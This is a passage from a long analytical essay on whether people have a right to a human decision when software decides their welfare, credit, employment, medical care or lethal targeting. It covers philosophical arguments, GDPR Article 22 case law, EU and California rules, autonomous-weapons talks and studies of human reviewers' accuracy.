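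In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that human decisions are more respectful in practice than automated ones. An official may judge a claimant in moments, discuss her failings in front of others, or dislike her. Some people find software less humiliating. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same about an automated application.

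Susienka's side can answer that an official who sneers at a claimant breaks a duty that software doesn't have. The claimant can complain, and the employer can replace the official with someone better. This shows that a human can offer a kind of respect that software can't, but it doesn't help a claimant who never meets an official who offers it. An official who decides 100 claims in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. An institution that defends human decisions on grounds of respect has to give its officials more time than that.

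A human decision can also treat people as objects. Huq describes a German law that allowed the authorities to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. Germany's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006 because it violated the dignity of the people on board, even though no software was involved. Dignity therefore depends on what a decision does to people as well as who makes it.

### Noticing what no feature records

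The computer scientist Reuben Binns has defended human discretion as a matter of *individual justice*, which means judging each case on its own merits. The argument has three steps:

1. A person is entitled to have her own circumstances considered.
2. A model treats her as it learned to treat people with the same recorded features, while a human can notice a relevant fact that nobody recorded.
3. So a human should decide her case, or at least be able to change the result.

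Catherine Taylor lost a job because a background check confused her with a namesake. Huq retells Cathy O'Neil's account of how another automated check wrongly flagged Taylor when she applied for federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

One objection is that humans generalise too. A loan officer who trusts an applicant because she is a nurse is relying on what he knows about other nurses. If the complaint is that a model knows too little about her, engineers can give it more facts, including the letter she wrote to explain her situation. This would address the complaint as well as having a human decide.

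Huq finds more merit in a narrower version, which concerns evidence about the past. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, and a friend, who is looking at the screen, both believe it is blue now. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's depends on the screen's current color. If the screen were green, the friend would see that, but the owner would still believe it was blue.

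The difference between statistics about a group and evidence about an individual matters when an institution punishes people. If 90% of claimants in some trade work without declaring it, a benefits office that fines everyone in the trade will be right 90% of the time. But a claimant who declares all her income gets the same fine, so the fines give nobody a reason to be honest. A payslip is better evidence because it wouldn't exist if the claimant hadn't worked.

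Huq points out that deterring fraud is the state's interest, so this doesn't obviously give the claimant a complaint. But an honest claimant can surely object that nothing she did could have saved her from the fine. The fruit picker who got a mistaken debt notice from the Australian system needed the office to use his payslips, which software can read. So the argument shows that an office should punish people only on evidence of what they did themselves, not that a human has to weigh that evidence.

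The remaining argument for individual judgement is that a person can consider facts that nobody thought to ask about. Huq replies that such facts often make no legal difference. A driver who does 60 mph where the limit is 50 can't defend herself by proving that the road was empty. If the law had told her only to drive reasonably, the empty road would matter. So the argument is strongest where the law uses broad standards, such as hardship or the best interests of a child.

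Huq adds that even broad standards tend to turn into detailed rules once officials have applied them to thousands of cases. This is plausible for late tax returns, where people give the same excuses again and again, but less so for taking a child into care, where a family may be in a situation the agency has never seen.

### A judge who could stand in the same place

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that, in a liberal democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement by the same process. A judge who sends people to prison could be imprisoned herself, whereas software can't be imprisoned, fall ill or lose its home. If judging people legitimately requires sharing these risks, software shouldn't do it, however accurate it is. Susienka likewise thinks that handing such decisions to software ignores the importance of people's shared vulnerability.

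Shared exposure could matter because the people who run a process have a reason to keep it fair if they may face it themselves one day. It also expresses equality, since nobody is permanently in the role of judge or judged.

But many human decision-makers don't share the risk. A wealthy judge will probably never apply for housing benefit, and an immigration officer who decides on deportations can't be deported from her own country. Requiring only a remote possibility would do little to make judges careful, while requiring a realistic risk would disqualify many officials.

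People who favour software can also meet part of the demand for decision-makers who could face the same decision themselves. A tax office that uses a model to choose whom to audit could run it on its own managers and on the ministers who approved it, which would give them a reason to care about false positives. This wouldn't work for asylum claims, because the ministers won't be claiming asylum. Even for audits, the taxpayer still wouldn't have a judge who knows what it is like to fear one.

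Such a judge might also show mercy by softening a penalty that the rules allow. Huq thinks this can't support a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody has a right to it. But even without a right to mercy, a defendant may still have a claim to put his case to someone who could grant it.

### Acting for the right reasons

If a judge gives a defendant the sentence he deserves, but does so out of hatred, many people would say that she acted badly. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a related idea in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons. They hold that someone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. In their view, leaving a machine to kill is therefore wrong, other things being equal, even if it always chooses a legitimate target. They also argue that nobody can write moral judgement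 down as a set of rules, so programmers couldn't give it to a machine.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's on the ground that they rely on an incoherent assumption. If the machine really decides something, it is odd to say that it has no reasons, good or bad. If it doesn't, the people who built and deployed it made the decision, and they may have had excellent reasons.

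A defender could answer that those people had only general reasons. The officials who bought the parole software wanted to reduce crime, but none of them had a reason to keep this particular man in prison, because they had never heard of him. He is in prison because his score was too high. This reply makes the argument resemble Susienka's, since both require someone to consider the individual.

The claim about written rules is weaker against machine learning, which doesn't need them. But a model trained on judges' sentences learns from hateful judges as well as fair ones, and the sentences alone don't show which judges were fair.

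The argument also holds only "other things being equal." If software would prevent enough wrongful deaths or prison terms, that benefit could outweigh its lack of motives. And motives hardly matter for most decisions. For example, few people care why a clerk renewed their parking permit.

### Why a human decision could be worse

Huq gives the most thorough case against a right to a human decision. He argues that every automated decision already involves humans, because people choose a model's target, label its data and maintain it. The right therefore makes sense only as a right to have a human step in after the software has classified someone. He then asks whether this intervention would improve anything, and considers only high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as those about bail and welfare.

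Huq expects software to make fewer mistakes overall than most humans in decisions like these. He cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that, if courts had followed a model's forecasts in domestic violence cases, the share of released defendants who offended again would have fallen from 20% to 10%. The estimate covers only one kind of mistake, because it doesn't include how many more harmless people the courts would have kept in jail.

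A human who can overrule the software may therefore add mistakes (the section on human reviewers covers how often people improve on a machine's answer). Huq's main example is the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that American judges had to follow until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. He cites research by Crystal Yang, who found that differences between judges then doubled and racial disparities grew. Huq borrows the term *undue process* for a safeguard that does more harm than good. He concedes that differences between judges don't by themselves prove that sentencing got worse, since the old formula could have been consistently too harsh.

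Huq expects that letting only people who lost out ask for a human reviewer would fail as well, because people whom the software correctly refused will also appeal. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 200 of the others. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time corrects 42 mistakes but makes 60 new ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 118.

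These numbers support Huq only if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. The appeals replace 42 wrongful refusals with 60 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment, the appeals have done more good than harm, leaving aside the reviewer's salary. A claimant who can't pay her rent would consider a wrongful refusal much worse than that. Huq answers that wrongful payments also have victims, because the money could have gone to somebody in need. He also expects wealth, education and social class to affect who appeals, so the neediest may benefit least.

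Huq also objects that correcting one file leaves the software unchanged. If a model refuses people because its training data omit something important, he thinks the office should add the missing information instead of waiting for each person to complain. He worries that a right to human review would use up money that could pay for audits and better data. But the office first has to find out that something is missing. Complaints are one way to do this, and Huq accepts that they may help diagnose such problems.

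Huq's other replies concern what people expect from the state. To those who want a human to give them reasons, he points out that the US Supreme Court refuses to hear most cases without saying why. The designers of a model also have reasons for what they build, although they settle them long before anyone applies. He doubts that scattered individuals could use a right to a human decision to protect themselves against powerful institutions, as some people hope, because privacy rights that depend on consent have done little to restrain internet companies. He does see one benefit in making a human act each time, which is that it slows an institution down. This could be valuable if the alternative is a rapid increase in drone strikes.

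Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" in a broader sense than the statistical one, requiring the system to use sound training data, meet the standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He also thinks software is currently unsuitable for decisions that depend on ethical questions, or where nobody can measure what matters. Many trials involve such decisions, so he and Susienka disagree less about judges than their papers' titles suggest.

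### A right to a better decision

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who supports Huq's argument, writes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that if software does a job better, that is a reason not to force people to accept a human. His example is eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. He thinks people who wait years for a decision from a government agency might also welcome an automated system, and may in time demand a right to have a machine decide.

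A dispute over a used phone on eBay is very different from a custody dispute, and eBay customers chose to trade there. The main disagreement is also about what makes a decision "better". Software may do far better than humans if we count only mistakes and delays, but a human may do better at giving a person the chance to explain herself to somebody who can understand her. Somebody has to decide which of these things count before anyone can compare software with humans.

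In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human decision-maker where the stakes are highest, despite substantial evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and transport. This is puzzling if such laws exist only to prevent mistakes. But if Susienka is right that high stakes are what make a human decision-maker important, lawmakers would have a reason to require one in these cases even where doing so makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

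Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), examines the reasons behind the European version of the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Huq thinks the reasons don't justify the right, whereas Adams-Prassl thinks the right doesn't achieve what its supporters wanted. He still wants the law to protect people's ability to influence what happens to them, and proposes other ways to do it.

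His objections are clearer in the outline of a talk, Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*. A single rule for credit, health care and employment will be too vague to apply consistently or too detailed to suit every field. Adding a human can also make decisions worse. He suggests involving people at three other points:

- *Before the loop*, the people whom a system will affect help to shape it.
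- *After the loop*, a person can challenge a decision about her.
- *Above the loop*, somebody regularly reviews the effects of the whole system.

In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that having a human in the "loop", the process by which the system reaches each decision, may be "a good start" but often won't work. He would still ban full automation in particular cases, such as firing a worker, so he is arguing only against a general right to a human decision.

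His proposal keeps an individual's chance to have someone reconsider her case, which Huq would mostly give up. Huq's worry about appeals also applies to it, because the person who hears the challenge can make mistakes too. But a right may have failed so far only because institutions have given it too little time and money. We can learn little about what a careful official could do from a rule that lets a hurried one approve the software's answer.

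### What people say they want

In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they believed machines could not fully think or feel. The aversion remained even when the machine's decision had a good result. People seemed to accept a machine more easily if it only gave advice, but the researchers found the aversion hard to remove completely.

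Newer work suggests that some of this unease is about the quality of the decision. In two experiments published in 2022, the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than software judges. The difference was related more to how accurate and thorough people expected each judge to be than to distinctively human qualities. Giving people a hearing and a decision they could understand reduced the gap, even when software conducted the hearing and made the decision.

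Following public feeling can lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and it found defective pipes far less often. Most people would probably agree that pipes have no dignity to protect, so the residents' unease could not justify the extra digging.

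People's attitudes alone can't settle whether to reserve decisions for humans. People may prefer a human because they wrongly believe a human will be more accurate. They may also get used to software, and Huq suspects that what now seems dehumanising will seem sensible to our children. More basically, a majority can want something it has no right to impose. If 80% of people want a human to assess their benefit claims, the other 20% may want software because they expect an official to be prejudiced against them. They could decline a human decision if people merely had a *right* to one, but not if a rule *reserved* the decision for humans.

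People's attitudes matter when an institution depends on their cooperation. People who distrust an automated welfare system may not apply for money they are entitled to. Huq cites research by Tom Tyler and others that links fair treatment by officials to later obedience to the law, though he notes that Nagin and Telep have challenged it. If the link is real, the state has a reason to make its procedures feel fair, but the experiments on software judges suggest that it may be able to do so without a human decision-maker.

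### Where the two sides part

One disagreement is about whether institutions owe people more than accurate decisions. Suppose software would make 60 mistakes in 1,000 parole decisions and a board would make 90. Choosing the board means 30 more mistakes, some of which keep prisoners locked up for no good reason. In return, all 1,000 prisoners get someone who considers their lives and takes responsibility for the result. Susienka argues that this is worth something, but her argument doesn't establish whether it is worth 30 more mistakes. She leaves the boundaries of the right to public debate.

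American law already gives up some accuracy for other aims. For example, a criminal defendant may represent himself even if he would do better with a lawyer. Huq replies that most defendants use the same constitutional protection to choose a lawyer, so it mainly protects their choice of who acts for them rather than participation for its own sake. But protecting that choice is also an aim other than accuracy. Huq's own list of aims also includes privacy and equality, so he accepts that accuracy isn't all that matters. He and Susienka disagree about whether having a human decision-maker belongs on that list.

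They also disagree about when a human has to contribute. In an emergency stop, a human can contribute only beforehand, when engineers choose how the car will respond. Huq thinks the same can be true of a welfare office. Its staff can decide in advance which mistakes are worse, ask claimants what the form leaves out, and name the person who will answer for the system. He sees an advantage in this, because an official can't easily invent new reasons afterwards for a decision that follows published code.

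But the designers of a system cannot consider a particular claimant before they know she exists. The American home-care system counted an amputee as having no foot problems. Its designers could have added a question about amputations if one of them had thought of it, whereas an assessor with the power to depart from the form would only have had to look at the person.

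## Where rules require a human to decide

Many governments already require a human to take part in some automated decisions. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such rules, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the idea. It distinguishes three forms of the right, from weakest to strongest: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a ban on machines in certain kinds of decision.

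The three forms require very different amounts of human work. Suppose software assesses 1,000 benefit claims and would refuse 200 of them. If 50 of the refused claimants contest the result, people decide 50 claims. If a tenth of all claimants opt out beforehand, people decide 100. Under a complete ban, people decide all 1,000. If lawmakers ban only refusals by machine, the software approves 800 claims and people decide the other 200. Contesting and opting out help only claimants who know that a machine is involved and are able to object, while a ban applies even if the claimant does nothing.

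Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces the right to a human decision to a French law of 1978, which banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about people's conduct. He lists the reasons lawmakers have given since then, including arbitrary or discriminatory results, the lack of anyone accountable, and people's inability to take part in decisions about themselves. Shany thinks the right is becoming a universal human right, although its content still varies from one law to another. Huq complained in 2020 that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. Courts and legislatures have since had to define parts of it.

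### Article 22, clause by clause

The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It has four clauses.

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bad film recommendation does neither, but losing a benefit is a legal effect, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one.

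Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the clause works as a general ban, although it reads like a right to opt out. An institution has to arrange a human review before the decision, even if nobody asks for one.

Article 22(2) makes three exceptions. An institution may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

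When the institution relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to give her own point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

Article 22(4) restricts the exceptions when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. The institution may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in both cases.

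Article 22 of the GDPR bans some automated decisions and gives people a right to contest others. It mainly addresses mistakes, since a reviewer may notice what the software missed. It also keeps the institution legally answerable, because the regulation makes whoever controls the data responsible for the review.

To satisfy Article 22(1), a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the software's output, according to 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities that Levitina summarises. An employee who routinely applies the software's score doesn't count. A benefits officer who has to approve 300 files a day may have the authority to change a decision, but she has little time to consider other information.

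Levitina points out that an institution can add a human and then claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated. On a narrow reading of the law, it then has no duty to tell people that software was involved. A refused applicant who doesn't know about the software has no reason to ask whether the human did more than sign the decision. Levitina wants institutions to always tell people about the software and how much a human contributed. She also wants them to assess the reviewers' competence, which the GDPR leaves largely to the institution.

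### When a credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency instead of calculating their own, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the agency made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21).

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. It explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

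If the Court had accepted the agency's argument that it had decided nothing, the applicant could have ended up with nobody to question. The lender, which had made the decision, didn't know the agency's formula and could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a ban that applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. The agency can still score people's credit under one of the exceptions, and the Court left the German court to decide whether a national law provided one.

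This ruling mainly addresses the worries about missing reasons and missing responsibility, because it places the duties on the company that knows how the score was produced. Whether a decision counts as human now depends on what the lender's staff do. If loan officers depart from the agency's score in only 2 cases out of 100, the lender is probably drawing strongly on it, whatever powers the officers have on paper, but if they depart from it in 40, it probably isn't. The Court gave no percentage, and a low figure doesn't prove that the officers defer to the score, because they may have studied the files and reached the same answer.

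### What the company has to explain

Under Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, people subject to these decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that lawyers have argued over for years. The Court interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment.

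The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

That would be a counterfactual explanation, like telling the applicant in the earlier example that she would have got the loan if she had owed 2,000 less. The ruling lets the agency choose which of many true counterfactuals to report, so it could pick one that is useless to her.

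The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides what the company may keep secret.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that this sort of right can work for complex models, because explanations produced afterwards only approximate what the model did. He would allow full automation only for models that people can read, and never for predictions of what someone will choose to do, such as repaying a car loan. His objection is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which an engineer can check on the real system. But he is right that even an accurate explanation doesn't justify using the prediction.

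### Britain loosened the rule and the EU is considering it

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new provisions taking effect in February 2026. They let institutions automate significant decisions on almost any legal ground for using personal data, without a contract, a specific law or consent. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data.

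In return, the institution must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene. For most decisions, Britain has moved from a ban with exceptions to a right to contest, so a human may never look at the file of an applicant who doesn't object.

Much like the European guidelines, the act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". But it also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. This could settle doubtful cases faster than a court would, though it also allows a government to accept very little involvement.

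The European Commission proposed a smaller change on 19 November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception must show that automation is necessary. The Commission wanted to let companies use the exception even where a human could have made the decision. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that companies could then justify automation simply by designing a service that depends on it (interview with Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*).

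Member states seem to have been persuaded. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes several amendments to the GDPR in that position, none of them to Article 22. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Until both sides agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

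The package could still weaken Article 22 without changing its wording, because the article protects people only when a decision uses their personal data. Critics cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) think the Council's text would often put data linked to a user ID or an IP address outside the GDPR. The Society for Computers & Law, however, says the text keeps the current definition of personal data and clarifies when someone is identifiable. If the critics are right, some people would lose Article 22's protection.

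### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The act classifies many systems used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits as high-risk. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Where appropriate, that person must also be able to stop the system.

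The institution that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the act doesn't usually require them to decide each case. One person could oversee software that handles thousands of applications, provided she can intervene. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border work.

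Article 14 mainly addresses the worry about mistakes, including mistakes that recur across many cases and that no single appeal would reveal. It gives the refused applicant no right that she can invoke herself, but Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it would partly close the gap that Levitina identified.

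The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in other products. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists the lack of agreed technical standards among the reasons for the delay. Without such standards, makers will find it hard to prove that oversight is "effective", but until the duties apply, people will be scored by systems that nobody has had to design for effective oversight.

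### Firing workers and refusing treatment

Some rules apply to one kind of harmful decision. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, for example, concerns dismissal and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer who relies *primarily* on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

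The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that checks timecards and flags a worker for chronic absenteeism. A reviewer who opens her file finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to fire her.

The example also shows a weakness in SB 947, which lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with either the data the software used or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If he looks only at the timecards, he will see the same absences that the software detected and may well confirm the mistake. Under the guidelines on the GDPR, however, a reviewer should consider other information. SB 947 also sets no standard for the reviewer's training or independence.

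The act most directly addresses the worry about mistakes. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) that such systems are "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments". The act does less to ensure that workers are given reasons. An employer who relied primarily on the software must notify the worker in writing, name someone she can contact and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used, but doesn't have to explain how those data led to her dismissal. She also has no right to an internal appeal, though she can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

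The employer remains responsible, and once someone shows that an automated system played a part, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps the worker, who can't see how her manager used the score. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and the act doesn't define "primarily". According to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), litigants are likely to contest the word's meaning.

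Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. HR Dive reports that he objected that it burdened businesses using even harmless tools and didn't directly address misuse. His complaint is reasonable for software that schedules shifts, but the narrower act leaves out gig workers, whose accounts an app can close without any manager knowing who they are.

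The EU protects those workers more strongly. Ponce Del Castillo's *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (2026) describes the rules on human oversight and review in the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

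California has had a similar rule for health insurance since January 2025, when SB 1120 took effect. Insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. Software may still approve treatment, which makes sense if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval.

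SB 1120 specifies the human decision-maker in more detail than SB 947, requiring someone with relevant expertise who considers the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers also cannot base these decisions solely on data about groups. These requirements address the concern about mistakes in individual cases and make a licensed professional responsible for each refusal. A related California law from 2026, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

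### Weapons that choose their own targets

The demand for a human decision is strongest when the decision is whether to kill. Someone killed by mistake can't contest the decision, and armies won't let enemy soldiers opt out of automated targeting, so campaigners want a ban on weapons that kill without a human decision.

Once a human activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, striking when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot picks every target remotely isn't autonomous in this sense.

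The laws of war already apply to these weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But no treaty specifically requires a human to choose each target. States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons.

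The convention's 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and around 100 countries supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the convention works by consensus, one objection was enough to block the proposal.

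In the early hours of 21 November, the conference reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed chance to start negotiating binding rules at once, and reminded states that a month earlier, at the UN General Assembly, 163 of them had called for negotiations on an instrument. The difference between 163 and about 100 may mean that many governments want some agreement but aren't ready to insist on a binding one.

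Supporters of a ban don't all define human control the same way. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Neither proposal requires a human to approve every shot. For example, a ship's gun that automatically destroys incoming missiles could remain legal if its crew could predict and limit what it would fire at. Humans would then decide where, when and against what kind of object to use the gun.

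These proposals address the worry about mistakes, since unpredictable weapons endanger civilians. They also address the worry about responsibility, which Sparrow thought a just war requires. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will strike can hardly judge beforehand whether the harm to civilians will be disproportionate.

In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States and Russia argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Opponents of a ban have some strong arguments. A human may be too slow to stop a swarm of drones, just as the operator in Tempe was too slow to stop the car, and a more accurate weapon could kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. A state that gives up such weapons could also be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. These arguments support exceptions for defence against missiles and drones better than they support weapons that target people.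 Ukraine has the most reason to fear a disadvantage, but it was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Any of the objectors can block a binding text again in 2028. The supporters could then negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined the landmine treaty.

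## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Most rules that add a human reviewer to an automated decision rely on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. To do this, the reviewer has to notice which outputs are wrong, be free to change them, and leave the correct ones alone. Being free under the job description to disagree with the software doesn't make a reviewer good at choosing when to do so.

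### Why override rates prove nothing

One way to check a reviewer is to count how often she rejects the software's recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six systems in state and county welfare offices, uses the documented frequency of these rejections to judge whether human oversight exists in name only.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 of them right. A bored reviewer reverses 10% of the decisions at random. On average, she corrects 10 errors and overturns 90 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. A perfect reviewer would also reverse 10% of the decisions, but only the wrong ones, so the reversal rate alone doesn't show whether review improves accuracy.

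| Reviewer | Decisions reversed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| Right half the time she reverses | 100 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

All three reviewers agree with the software 90% of the time, so their agreement rate tells us nothing about whether they help. Write a for the software's accuracy, s for the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f for the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. Then

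final accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × s,

and review improves accuracy only if s / f is larger than a / (1 − a). With software that is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. At 99%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Better software therefore makes the reviewer's job harder. (As in the earlier example of appeals, this formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.)

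### Two scores for the same applicant

It is hard to test whether a score sways officials making real decisions, because deliberately showing them a score that is too low would be unfair to the applicant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by using predictive multiplicity, which means that models of about equal accuracy can give the same person different scores. They trained two such models and randomly chose which one's score the admissions officers saw.

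The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Both models estimated an applicant's probability of admission from the same kinds of information, such as grades, essays and activities. One was trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. On a ranking measure where random guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.87 and 0.88. Officers saw a number from 1 to 10 beside each file and didn't know which model had produced it.

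The models gave different numbers to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. Among these, the university admitted about 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower number and 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Larger gaps between the two numbers did not consistently have larger effects.

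So officers weren't simply copying the score. Lee and colleagues calculate that their data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. A smaller effect remains possible, and it could matter to applicants: only 4% of them get in, so one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

It also can't distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who considered it but rightly distrusted small differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. The researchers take this as a sign that scores influenced the decisions, but officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern, because the models had been trained to predict that office's own decisions.

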